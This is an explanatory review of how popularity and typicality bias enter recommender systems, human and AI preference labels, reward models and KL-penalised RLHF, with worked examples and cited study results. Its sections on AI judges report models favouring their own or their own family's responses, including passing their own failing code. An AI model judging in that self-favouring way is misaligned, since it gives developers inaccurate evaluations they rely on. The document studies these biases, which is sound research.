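Recommender systems may not be wrong to favor popular items, because popularity partly reflects quality. In the Music Lab experiments, better songs did better on average. *The Problem With the Problem With Popularity Bias* cites a 2021 paper by Zhao and others that found that more popular items had higher average ratings in most datasets, though not in Amazon's music data. Those ratings are weak evidence of quality, since they too are missing not at random and may reflect other people's opinions. Still, a recommender that ignored popularity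 entirely would probably discard useful information, especially when recommending to users it knew little about.

Zhao's team proposed TIDE, a model that splits an item's popularity into a lasting part, which it treats as quality, and a part that fades with time, which it treats as conformity. It drops only the fading part when making recommendations. TIDE improved ranking accuracy by about 20% over the best rival on one Amazon dataset, but the team reported no test on a live service. The method also assumes that lasting popularity reflects quality, so it would rate a film as good even if the film stayed famous because the service kept promoting it.

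Another answer is PDA, short for popularity-bias deconfounding and adjusting, from the 2021 paper *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation*. It treats popularity as a confounder, because popularity affects both which items the system shows and which ones users click. In training, PDA predicts clicks from

match × popularity^γ,

where γ sets the strength of popularity's effect. Since the formula accounts for popularity separately, the match term has less need to absorb it. The recommender can then rank items by match alone, or multiply the match by a forecast of each item's future popularity.

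If film A has a match of 0.5 and a forecast popularity of 0.9, and film B has 0.8 and 0.2, B wins on match alone. B still wins with γ at 0.1, by 0.68 to 0.49, but with γ at 0.5, A wins by 0.47 to 0.36. PDA thus lets designers choose how much popularity affects the final ranking. But the forecast doesn't separate good films from fashionable ones. Restoring popularity can improve click predictions even when the crowd misjudges quality, so better predictions don't prove that the method has recovered quality.

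Testing remains a weak point for all these methods. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a systematic review, notes that tests on fixed data can detect existing bias but can't show how retraining amplifies it. The test data may also come from an earlier recommender, and Chaney and colleagues point out that such data favour new systems that resemble the old one.

Researchers disagree about what they should measure. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) calls popularity bias a contested concept and finds that studies often use the same metrics for different goals, such as fairness to items, diversity or novelty. These goals can conflict with serving users well. *Popularity bias reduction in multi-criteria recommender systems* observes that many methods rank popular items lower without checking whether a particular user prefers them.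 Recommending obscure films to everyone would lower the average popularity of the recommendations, but it would serve someone who likes hits poorly.

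## Do labellers prefer likely text?

A labeller comparing two responses sees both, whereas a recommender's users can click only on what the system shows them. So if the labels favour frequent text, the cause must be the labeller's taste, not exposure. Zhang and colleagues argue that people do prefer familiar text, and call this typicality bias. They explain the preference using psychology and measure familiarity by a base model's log-likelihood. They test whether labellers favour the more likely of two equally correct responses. If labellers do, tuning should concentrate a model's output on responses that were already probable, to a degree set by the exponent γ.

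### The psychology of familiarity

The best-known finding Zhang and colleagues cite is the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. Another is that processing fluency, the ease with which someone takes in information, tends to make text seem truer and better. They also cite the availability heuristic, by which things that come easily to mind seem more likely, and schema congruity theory, which predicts that people are less critical of information that fits their expectations.

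Most of this research predates chatbots, so it gives a reason to suspect a bias in preference labels but doesn't measure its size. Some of it also suggests that people don't always prefer what is more familiar. *Schema Congruity as a Basis for Product Evaluation* (Meyers-Levy and Tybout, 1989) reports three experiments on new products, with results that fit the theory that people rate moderately unusual products above both typical and extremely unusual ones. A follow-up, *The Moderating Role of Prior Knowledge in Schema-Based Product Evaluation*, found this pattern only among people who knew little about the type of product. Experts' ratings didn't depend on how typical the product was.

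If labellers treat text the same way, non-experts should like slightly unusual responses best. Similarly, Meister and colleagues found that people rated text highest when it was about as predictable as ordinary human writing. A formula in which reward rises steadily with likelihood can't describe a peak in the middle, but it could still be roughly right if most of the responses labellers compare are less likely than those at the peak.

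### The HelpSteer test

To estimate α, the weight their reward formula gives to log-likelihood, Zhang and colleagues needed a dataset with quality ratings separate from overall preference. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes one. A 43-billion-parameter model wrote four responses to each of about 10,000 prompts, and some 200 contractors in the United States scored them from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The contractors rated each response on its own, so the dataset contains no direct comparisons.

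Zhang and colleagues paired responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score, which gave 6,874 pairs. They calculated each response's average log-likelihood per token under two base models, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which response had the higher helpfulness score. They also fitted the model to 28,283 pairs whose correctness scores could differ, with the difference included as a predictor.

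| Pairs | Base model | α | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,874, equal correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 | 1.42 |
| 6,874, equal correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.65 | 1.47 |
| 28,283, adjusted for correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 1.80 |
| 28,283, adjusted for correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.49 | 1.83 |

The standard errors are about 0.07 for the matched pairs and 0.05 for the larger set, so these results are very unlikely to be due to chance. An α of 0.57 means that a response whose log-likelihood is higher by 1 per token has a 64% chance of being rated more helpful. Most matched pairs differ by less than that, since the odds ratio implies that the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.6. A difference of 0.6 gives the response with the higher log-likelihood a 59% chance.

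The larger set has a lower α but a higher odds ratio, because its likelihood differences vary about twice as much and so one standard deviation is a bigger difference. Pairs that differ in correctness must also tend to differ more in likelihood, as we would expect if bad responses are often unlikely.

These estimates use the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula for γ uses the total for the whole response. For two responses of equal length, dividing the estimated α by the number of tokens converts it to the scale the formula uses. HelpSteer responses average about 500 characters, or perhaps 120 tokens, so 0.57 would become about 0.005. Using 0.57 in the formula without converting it would greatly exaggerate the sharpening.

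### What equal correctness leaves out

Only pairs with the same correctness score but different helpfulness scores can inform the matched regression, so something other than rated correctness must explain the difference in helpfulness. It might be typicality, but a more ordinary candidate is coherence, which the contractors' guidelines define as consistency and clarity of expression. HelpSteer's coherence ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, second only to correctness at 0.85.

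Coherence is a particular problem because likelihood partly measures it. Wang and colleagues measured coherence automatically with a base model's perplexity, taking lower perplexity to mean more coherent text. Perplexity falls as the average log-likelihood per token rises. The model they chose distinguished original documents from shuffled copies with more than 98% accuracy. So a positive α could mean that people like familiar text, or that they like coherent text, which is easier for the base model to predict.

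The regressions that Zhang and colleagues report include only likelihood and correctness. HelpSteer also includes coherence ratings, so researchers could match pairs on both correctness and coherence. If α stayed near 0.57 among those pairs, the case for typicality bias would be much stronger.

Length could matter too, even with per-token averages. The first few tokens of a text are often the hardest to predict, and they count for less in the average of a long response. Longer responses may therefore look more typical. The contractors gave somewhat higher helpfulness scores to more verbose responses (a correlation of 0.26), so a preference for detail could be mistaken for a preference for likely text.

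The correctness scores are also coarse. Two responses that both score 3 may not be equally accurate, and if the likelier one is usually more accurate, α will be too high. But α will be too low if familiar wording inflated the correctness scores. I suspect the missing control for coherence matters most, but the published regressions don't show whether it does.

### Four more datasets

Zhang and colleagues then ran a simpler check on four preference datasets. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each and used five base models of 4 to 70 billion parameters to count how often the preferred response was also the more likely one.

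| Dataset | Source of the labels | Preferred response was likelier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8–61.7% |

All 20 figures are above 50%, although the lowest is within sampling error of 50%. The paper describes the results as evidence about human annotators, but GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and Skywork's labels come from a mixture of sources. The summaries, which people did label, show the weakest effect. HelpSteer2 also has human ratings, but its results are similar to UltraFeedback's, so the difference isn't simply due to whether people or machines did the labelling.

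This leaves most of the preference unexplained. We would see a rate of 60% if labellers chose the likelier response because of its likelihood in 20 of every 100 pairs, and likelihood had no effect on their choices in the other 80. Even the highest rate in the table would require only about 23 such pairs. Some of the remainder is noise, since labellers often disagree with one another, but always guessing the likelier response would still predict their choices poorly.

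The check also does not control for quality, so it shows only that likelihood and preference are correlated in these datasets. The claim that one influences the other depends on the HelpSteer regression.

### Trying to vary likelihood alone

Independent re-tests on human labels are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues presented their work at ICML in 2026, and other researchers have cited the result without repeating the test. For example, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) mentions it as one explanation for why preference tuning reduces variety, but the paper's experiments are on supervised fine-tuning.

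Part of the reason may be that suitable texts are hard to make. For a study of AI judges, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried to produce pairs of equally good stories that differed only in likelihood, and found it surprisingly difficult. They used Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, to write very short stories, and tried three ways of getting less predictable ones:

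- Asking Zephyr for an improbable story made no clear difference to how predictable the result was.
- Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 lowered the average log-likelihood by 0.77 per token, but it also hurt the stories. The two researchers, reading blind, scored four of them 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence. All four ordinary stories scored 5.
- Choosing the less predictable of two ordinary stories gave a smaller gap, of about 0.18. The researchers read the four pairs with the widest gaps, and two of the less predictable stories scored only 1 and 2.

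The researchers read eight pairs of stories and preferred the more predictable story in six. This would appear as typicality bias in a regression on likelihood alone, but readers can dislike a less predictable story for reasons other than its unfamiliarity. For example, one had a map showing a river that, according to the next line, hadn't existed for centuries.

Eight pairs and two readers are too few to show how common the problem is, and a stronger model might write stories that are both unusual and coherent. Still, the experiment shows that the confounding happens in practice, since lowering the likelihood of this model's writing often lowered its quality as well.

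### Do AI judges prefer likely text?

Language models now supply many preference labels, so their preferences can affect the reward too. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) had language models judge pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a dataset of 33,000 conversations in which people had already chosen between two models' responses. They grouped the results by the difference in perplexity between the two responses.

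Most of the judges favoured responses that were more predictable to them, and four of the six tested did so more strongly than people. Later Llama models showed the same pattern. If likely responses were simply better, people should favour them as strongly as the judges do. Another possible explanation for the gap is that a judge might give more weight than people do to some quality, such as tidy structure, that makes text predictable.

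Later studies suggest that likelihood explains only part of these judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which tested judges on answers in different languages, found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in the answers' log-perplexity, which account for 9% to 16% of the variation. At equal perplexity, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

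In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments in which models from four families compared responses written by models from those families. They held the writer fixed and varied the judge, so a family couldn't look biased just because its models wrote better responses. Responses got 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in their own family than from judges in other families.

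Judges also assigned higher probability to text from their own family, with an average log-probability per token of −0.69, compared with −1.38 for other families' text. When Awuni and colleagues added likelihood to a regression that already controlled for estimated quality, style and length, the same-family effect fell by 61%. They caution that this isn't the share of the effect that likelihood causes, because something else could lead a judge both to assign a response higher probability and to prefer it.

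In the same regression, one standard deviation of extra likelihood raised a response's odds of winning by about 15%. This is well below the 42% to 47% in the matched HelpSteer pairs, though the figures aren't directly comparable. The AI judges changed their verdict in more than half the comparisons when the responses swapped places. The study counted these as ties, which would hide part of any real preference.

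Tuning doesn't seem to add much to a judge's preference for likely text, at least in small models. Nik Khah and Bahreini had two 7-billion-parameter models choose the better of two stories at each stage of their training. The base version of OLMo-2 slightly preferred predictable stories, by 2 or 3 percentage points on a typical pair, while Zephyr's base model had no clear preference. By their best estimates, later training raised the preference for predictable stories by less than one point, though the data can't rule out a rise of about 5 points on the pairs with the widest gaps in predictability.

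Familiarity from training may not explain all of AI judges' preferences. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that AI judges of creative writing strongly favoured the work of reasoning models. Most of the judges were Llama models that predate reasoning models, so they probably didn't learn this preference from reasoning models' output in their training data. The paper suggests that they may have been responding to surface style, such as sentence length.

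A judge model's preference for likely text depends on the likelihoods it assigns itself, while the KL penalty uses the reference model's. The two sets of likelihoods will be closest when both models come from the same family. A judge from another family may reward text that it assigns high likelihood but that the model in training would rarely write.

### Do AI judges prefer their own responses?

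Language models can usually predict their own writing easily, so a model judge that prefers predictable text should prefer its own. An early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), reported that GPT-4 favoured itself with a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 with a 25% higher one, but described the data as too limited to be conclusive.

Wataoka and colleagues found a much larger effect for GPT-4. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges, three of which slightly undervalued their own responses. They attribute self-preference to low perplexity (high predictability), because most judges treated equally predictable responses alike, whoever had written them. They couldn't test this explanation on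 GPT-4 because its perplexities weren't available.

GPT-4's result may also exaggerate the bias. People preferred its response in 88% of the decisive comparisons, so the other 12% may have included many close calls that any judge would sometimes get wrong. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested judges on tasks with checkable answers and found that much of their self-preference was justified because their own answers were better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions that the judge itself had answered badly.

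Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether judges favour their own bad responses because they wrote them. They took cases where the judge's own response was wrong or inferior and replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior response to the same question. A judge that was merely confused should favour both about equally. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

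The remaining 10.4% was unevenly spread. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average preference of 62%, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same test, the difference was close to zero.

The result of this control is strong evidence against most claims of self-preference, but weaker evidence against a general preference for likely text. If a judge favours predictable text no matter who wrote it, and the substitute response is just as predictable as the judge's own, the judge will favour both equally. The subtraction will then remove this bias along with the confusion.

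Clear criteria don't fully solve the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 judges whether code would pass particular tests, then compared their answers with the real results. Eight judges were significantly more likely to pass failing code if they had written it. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely, but 97% of its verdicts were correct, so this ratio compares small error rates. A model that misunderstands a task may write faulty code and then approve it for the same reason, without recognising or favouring its own style. But Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related to a judge's ability to identify its own responses, so recognition may play a part.

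In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story ideas from the same 200 prewritten sentences. The models then rated one another's sets without knowing who had chosen them. Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference after adjusting for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. This fits the idea that familiar wording causes the bias, because every set drew on the same sentences, but it also fits the view that much of the self-preference in earlier studies was a measurement error.

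The judges rated a set 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale when told that it was their own than when told that another model had chosen it, whether or not the claim was true. The likelihood of the text can't explain this, because the sets were the same. Developers can avoid this bias by not telling the judge who wrote each response.

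## Do reward models add a preference for frequent text?

If labellers prefer likely text, a reward model trained on their choices will probably pick up that preference. But a reward model could also favour likely text when its labellers don't, because developers build it from a language model that has already learned to predict text.

### How fair labels could still produce a bias

A reward model starts with the layers of a model trained to predict text, plus a new last layer. The new layer calculates the reward from the hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Training on preference pairs usually adjusts the earlier layers too, but the hidden state may well still contain information about how predictable the response was.

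Even if labellers care only about quality, a reward model can learn to use a response's likelihood when scoring it. If likely responses are better on average, likelihood is a useful extra clue because the model can't measure quality perfectly.

For example, let q be a response's quality and ℓ its log-likelihood, both normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and with a correlation of 0.5. Let s be the model's direct but noisy reading of quality, equal to q plus an independent error that varies as much as q does. The best estimate of quality is then

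0.43 × s + 0.29 × ℓ.

When two responses are equally good, the likelier one will get a higher score on average, even though no labeller favoured it for being likely. If the error's variance falls to a tenth of its original value, the weight on ℓ falls to 0.06. A reward model that estimates quality accurately therefore gives likelihood little weight.

The base model can also influence scores where the labels give little guidance. Many scoring rules may fit the same preference pairs about equally well but disagree about other text. Jiang and colleagues point out that developers don't train reward models to recognise several responses as equally good. The standard method instead uses pairs in which one response is always labelled as better.

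Neither argument implies that the reward is just a measure of likelihood. The new last layer usually starts with random weights, so the reward model has no built-in preference for likely text when training begins.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for a bias toward frequent text in ten open reward models, all built from versions of Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for the Llama models and 256,000 for the Gemma models, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code. They repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

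Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' scores for each word with how often it appears in written and spoken English. More common words tended to score higher. But common words also tend to be more positive, and a positive word is usually a better answer to a question about the greatest thing, so they repeated the analysis, controlling for sentiment (how positive or negative a word is). The table gives the number of reward models with a statistically significant preference for common words.

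| Question | No control | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

For "best", sentiment seems to account for much of the pattern. For "worst", controlling for sentiment slightly strengthens the pattern, as we would expect if the positive tone of common words had been hiding part of the effect. The difference between "best" and "greatest" is harder to explain, since the reward models scored words very similarly for both. It may only reflect how many results fell just above or just below the significance threshold. These counts also don't measure the size of the effect.

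Christian and colleagues suggest that the base model's predictions may carry over into the reward. The labels could be responsible instead, because a reward model trained on the judgments of people who like familiar text would show the same pattern. The frequency analysis also controls only for sentiment, which is a crude measure of how good an answer is. "Life" might score higher than an equally positive but rarer word because people think it is a better answer. The team had human rankings of thousands of people, things and concepts from a website called EloEverything, and adding these as a control would make the test stronger.

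Some results also count against a simple preference for likely text. One Gemma-based reward model ranked "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012, close behind "love". Fine-tuned language models tended to give the highest next-token probabilities to common words such as "The" and "A", whereas the reward models' top-ranked words were mostly ones that answer the question, such as "love" and "freedom".

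### The same labels with different base models

Researchers can separate the base model's influence from that of the labels by training reward models from different base models on identical data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues did this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), after finding a difference between the ten existing reward models.

They used two categories from psychology. Agency words concern individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and communion words concern relationships ("love", "family"). Across 27 positive prompts, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. Across 27 negative prompts, such as those asking for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The groups' averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), a medium-sized effect. Among their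 ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The same difference appeared in the log-probabilities of the language models themselves, both in the instruction-tuned versions and in those trained only to predict text. The researchers also compared instruction-tuned models from the two families, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairings, the Llama model leaned more towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model more towards "Love".

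In the controlled experiment, the team trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same 77,000 preference pairs with the same settings. The gap between them was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed during roughly the first third of training, but it did not disappear. Since the labels were identical, the remaining difference must have come from the starting models.

More preference data narrowed the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs, the gap largely disappeared only at about 100,000, and the source of the data made little difference. Reward models built from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, had an even stronger communion preference than the Gemma-based ones, and 100,000 pairs didn't close their gap with either the Llama-based or the Gemma-based models.

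Two other reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their developers designed the training to preserve the base models' ability to generate text, which might also have preserved their biases. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that choice, so it's only weak evidence that a reward model retains more of the base model's preferences when training preserves more of the base model.

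These experiments show that reward models inherit something from their base models, but not that they reward likelihood. Suppose each reward were the sum of a shared judgement learned from the labels and α times the base model's log-probability. Subtracting one reward from the other would leave

r_Llama − r_Gemma = α × (log π_Llama − log π_Gemma).

The results for agency and communion words fit this equation. But a Llama-based reward model might instead inherit a specific association between freedom and greatness. That association would make "freedom" both a probable answer for the language model and a high-scoring one for the reward model, even if the reward model didn't favour probable text in general. If likelihood itself raised the reward, more probable words should also score higher when they have no connection to values, and so should more probable wordings of the same idea.

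### Do reward models favour their own base model's writing?

A reward model that inherited a preference for likely text should favour responses from its own base model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RewardBench 2* while developing a benchmark for reward models. They used reward models built from Tulu, Llama and Qwen to rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts.

This study, like Awuni and colleagues' study of AI judges, held the responses fixed and varied which model scored them. Reward models ranked text from their own base model or its close relatives slightly but significantly higher than other reward models did.

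This remained true when the researchers separated the reward models by training data, but the data also mattered. Reward models trained on a preference dataset that included Tulu's responses favoured Tulu's writing more than reward models trained on another dataset did. The study didn't measure the probability of each response, so the result could be explained by either likelihood or shared ideas about what makes a good answer.

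Reward models can also inherit useful strengths from the models they are built from. With the same training data, a reward model built from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct scored 71.6% on the benchmark's maths questions, while one built from a Llama model ten times as large scored 69.9%. This is consistent with Qwen's own strength in maths.

A related experiment suggests that matching the reward model to the model in training can help. Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune a Tulu model that averaged 54.1 across nine tests. Reward models built from the same line of Tulu models, with suitable training data and reasonable benchmark scores, raised the average to around 60. Three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised it to only 54.5 to 56.4, even though they had higher benchmark scores and were better at picking the best of 16 responses from the same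 Tulu model.

Both groups descend from the same Llama base model, so the difference must come from later training. The gains appeared on tests of ability as well as in the reward, so a reward model from the same lineage isn't necessarily a worse guide to quality. But the experiment doesn't show whether a preference for familiar writing helped, hurt or made no difference.

### What happens with full responses

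In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used five reward models to score 4,800 full responses to 2,400 real user prompts. They also calculated each response's log-likelihood per byte under ten language models. From each language model's value, they subtracted the median of the other nine. A high result means the response was unusually predictable under that model compared with the others.

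The average correlation between this measure and the reward, ignoring signs, was 0.08 to 0.12 depending on the reward model, or about 1% of the variation in how the rewards ranked the responses. For each reward model, the largest correlation with a particular language model was between 0.23 and 0.37 in size, or about 5% to 14% of the variation. Some were negative, so the reward models gave lower scores to text that suited certain language models.

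If reward models mainly favoured text that was likely under their own base model, the correlation with that model should be the highest. It wasn't for any of the four reward models whose base was among the ten:

| Reward model | Correlation with its own base model | Correlation with Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.06 | 0.24 |
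| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.05 | 0.37 |

The fifth reward model, an older one built from DeBERTa, also had its highest positive correlation with Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.18. None of the five was built from Qwen2.5-7B, so inheritance from a base model can't easily explain this. The preference data might have contained many responses in a similar style, or Qwen2.5-7B might be relatively good at predicting the kinds of text that deserve high rewards.

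The analysis also pools responses to different prompts. If maths questions happened to get higher rewards and also suited Qwen2.5-7B, reward would correlate with how well a response suited Qwen2.5-7B, even if the reward model had no preference between answers to the same question. Fein and colleagues describe the sensitivity to style as entangled with content, and expect it to be hard to remove from the reward model's hidden states with simple methods.

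Subtracting the median removes the likelihood that all the models share, so a cliché that every language model predicts easily scores near zero. The study therefore tests whether reward models prefer particular models' styles, and doesn't show whether they favour commonplace text in general.

Some evidence suggests that reward models do not add a preference for frequent text. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compares average rewards across languages, using four reward models and four task categories. Languages with less likely text received higher rewards in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task, with an average correlation of 0.38. In one of the two exceptions, a Gemma-based model on reasoning tasks, the correlation was −0.66.

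But this compares whole languages, not two responses to one request. It also uses total likelihood, so a language that needs more tokens to express the same content will tend to look less likely. The result shows that reward doesn't always rise with likelihood, but it is weak evidence about whether a reward model would score a stock phrase above a fresh one in English.

### An experiment that could settle it

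A decisive experiment would need full responses, labels known to be fair and a way to vary likelihood without changing quality. Researchers could start with questions whose answers a program can check, and always label the correct response as the better one. They could then train reward models from several base models on two sets of pairs:

- In a balanced set, the correct response would be the likelier one in exactly half the pairs, with lengths matched. Likelihood would then be no help in predicting the labels.
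- In a natural set, correct responses would be likelier more often than not, as they may be in ordinary data. The labels would still be fair, but likelihood would be a useful clue.

The test itself would use new pairs of rewordings that independent readers had judged equally good. Nik Khah and Bahreini had trouble producing such pairs, which suggests that making them would be the hardest part.

If the reward models trained on the balanced set still scored the likelier wording higher, the preference would have come from the base model, not the labels. Each reward model's preference should then match its base model's likelihoods more closely than those of the other base models, unless they all assign higher likelihood to the same wording. If only the natural set produced the preference, the reward models would have learned to use likelihood as a clue to quality. Also training on ordinary human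 labels would show how much the labellers add to the preference, and repeating the experiment with more pairs would show whether it fades as the agency and communion gap did.

Researchers could run a smaller test with existing data. *RewardBench 2* includes 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Malik and colleagues check whether a reward model's rewards differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right answers. Their score doesn't depend on which right answer gets the highest reward, but researchers could compare the rewards for "red" and "indigo" with each word's probability under the base model. These answers are very short, so the result might not apply to whole paragraphs.

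## What the training objective does with base-model probability

Even with fair labellers and a perfectly accurate reward model, the tuned model wouldn't write only the best responses, because the KL penalty makes the optimum of the training objective depend on the reference model's probabilities as well as on the reward.

### Prior times evidence

For a single prompt, the objective is an average, over the responses y that the model writes, of

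r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

To find the model π that makes this as large as possible, it helps to define a new distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β × log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z.

If we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, π_ref cancels and we are left with

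β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best model is π*.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the weight of new evidence. The reference model is the prior, and exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence that a response is good. A smaller β makes the evidence count for more.

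The formula is easiest to use for comparing two responses:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

A response that starts out a thousand times less likely than another needs a reward 6.9 × β higher to become equally likely. That difference is 0.69 when β is 0.1 and 6.9 when β is 1.

Without a penalty, the ideal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, however small its lead. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. The blog version of their paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, describes a model that earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". One mention earned the full reward, but training still produced repetitive text that mentioned Paris as often as possible.

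Real training only approximates π*. Runs stop early, and the network may not be able to represent the distribution exactly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. It cites experiments by Gao and others in which the penalty raised the reward-model score at the same distance but not the true reward. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction in which training pushes a model than to where the model ends up.

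### Three responses and a biased label

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. Only C is good, so it has a true reward of 1 and the others have 0.

With β at 0.5, C's probability is multiplied by e², or about 7.4, which gives it a weight of 0.74 against 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. Dividing by the total of 1.64 gives C 45%, A 37% and B 18%, so tuning has made the good response more than four times as common.

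Now suppose that the labellers also like likely text, so that the reward is r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y). The extra term multiplies each response's weight by π_ref(y)^(α/β), and the solution becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Zhang and colleagues use the special case of this result in which the responses are equally good. The 1 in γ comes from the KL penalty, and α/β comes from the labels. With α and β both at 0.5, γ is 2, and the weights are 0.36 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.074 for C. C therefore gets only 14% of the probability, while A rises from 60% to 69%, although A is no better than B and worse than C.

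One obvious remedy is to weaken the penalty. The table shows how often the ideal model would write C:

| β | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 12% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 14% | 8% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 32% | 1.3% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 57% | 0.1% |

With fair labels, weakening the penalty soon makes C dominate. Weakening it helps much more slowly when α is 0.5, and makes things worse when α is 0.7.

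To see where the change comes, note that C overtakes A when exp(1/β) exceeds 6^γ, because A starts out six times as likely. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β turns this into

α + β < 1 / ln 6, or about 0.56.

With fair labels, the model favors C over A for any β below 0.56. With α at 0.5, β has to be below about 0.06. If α is above 0.56, no penalty is weak enough, because A's biased reward is higher than C's. Weakening the penalty reduces the prior's influence but leaves the bias in the labels, so the model follows those biased labels more closely.

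Researchers could try to tell the prior and the label bias apart by training the same model with several penalties and checking whether the gap between equally good responses widens as the penalty weakens. In the example of the two equally bad responses, A stays exactly twice as common as B at any β if the labels are fair. With biased labels (α = 0.5), A is four times as common when β is 0.5 and 64 times as common when β is 0.1. Real training is noisier than the formula, but a steady widening would suggest that the reward rather than the penalty is causing it.

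The HelpSteer estimate of α, 0.57, applies to the per-token average, so calculating γ requires dividing it by the response's length. With β at 0.1, a 200-token response has a coefficient of about 0.003 and a γ of about 1.03. For a 20-token joke, γ would be about 1.3. If labellers really do respond to the per-token average, the sharpening should be stronger for short responses.

For responses of realistic length, the reference model's prior can matter far more than the label bias. If the average log-probabilities of two 200-token responses differ by 0.05 per token, the reference model assigns the likelier one about 22,000 times the probability of the other. A label bias of the size found in HelpSteer would multiply those odds by 1.3.

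### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to the prior itself. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% another, they want the tuned model to give the answers in those proportions.

Xiao and colleagues give an example prompt that asks for a drink suggestion. Suppose 60% of people would rather hear "tea" than "coffee", and the reward model represents this perfectly. If the reference model suggests tea 10% of the time and coffee 90%, then with β at 1 the ideal tuned model suggests tea only 14% of the time. If the reference model suggests tea 1% of the time, the tuned model suggests it 1.5% of the time. An answer with no probability under the reference model never appears, however many people prefer it. The researchers call this extreme case preference collapse.

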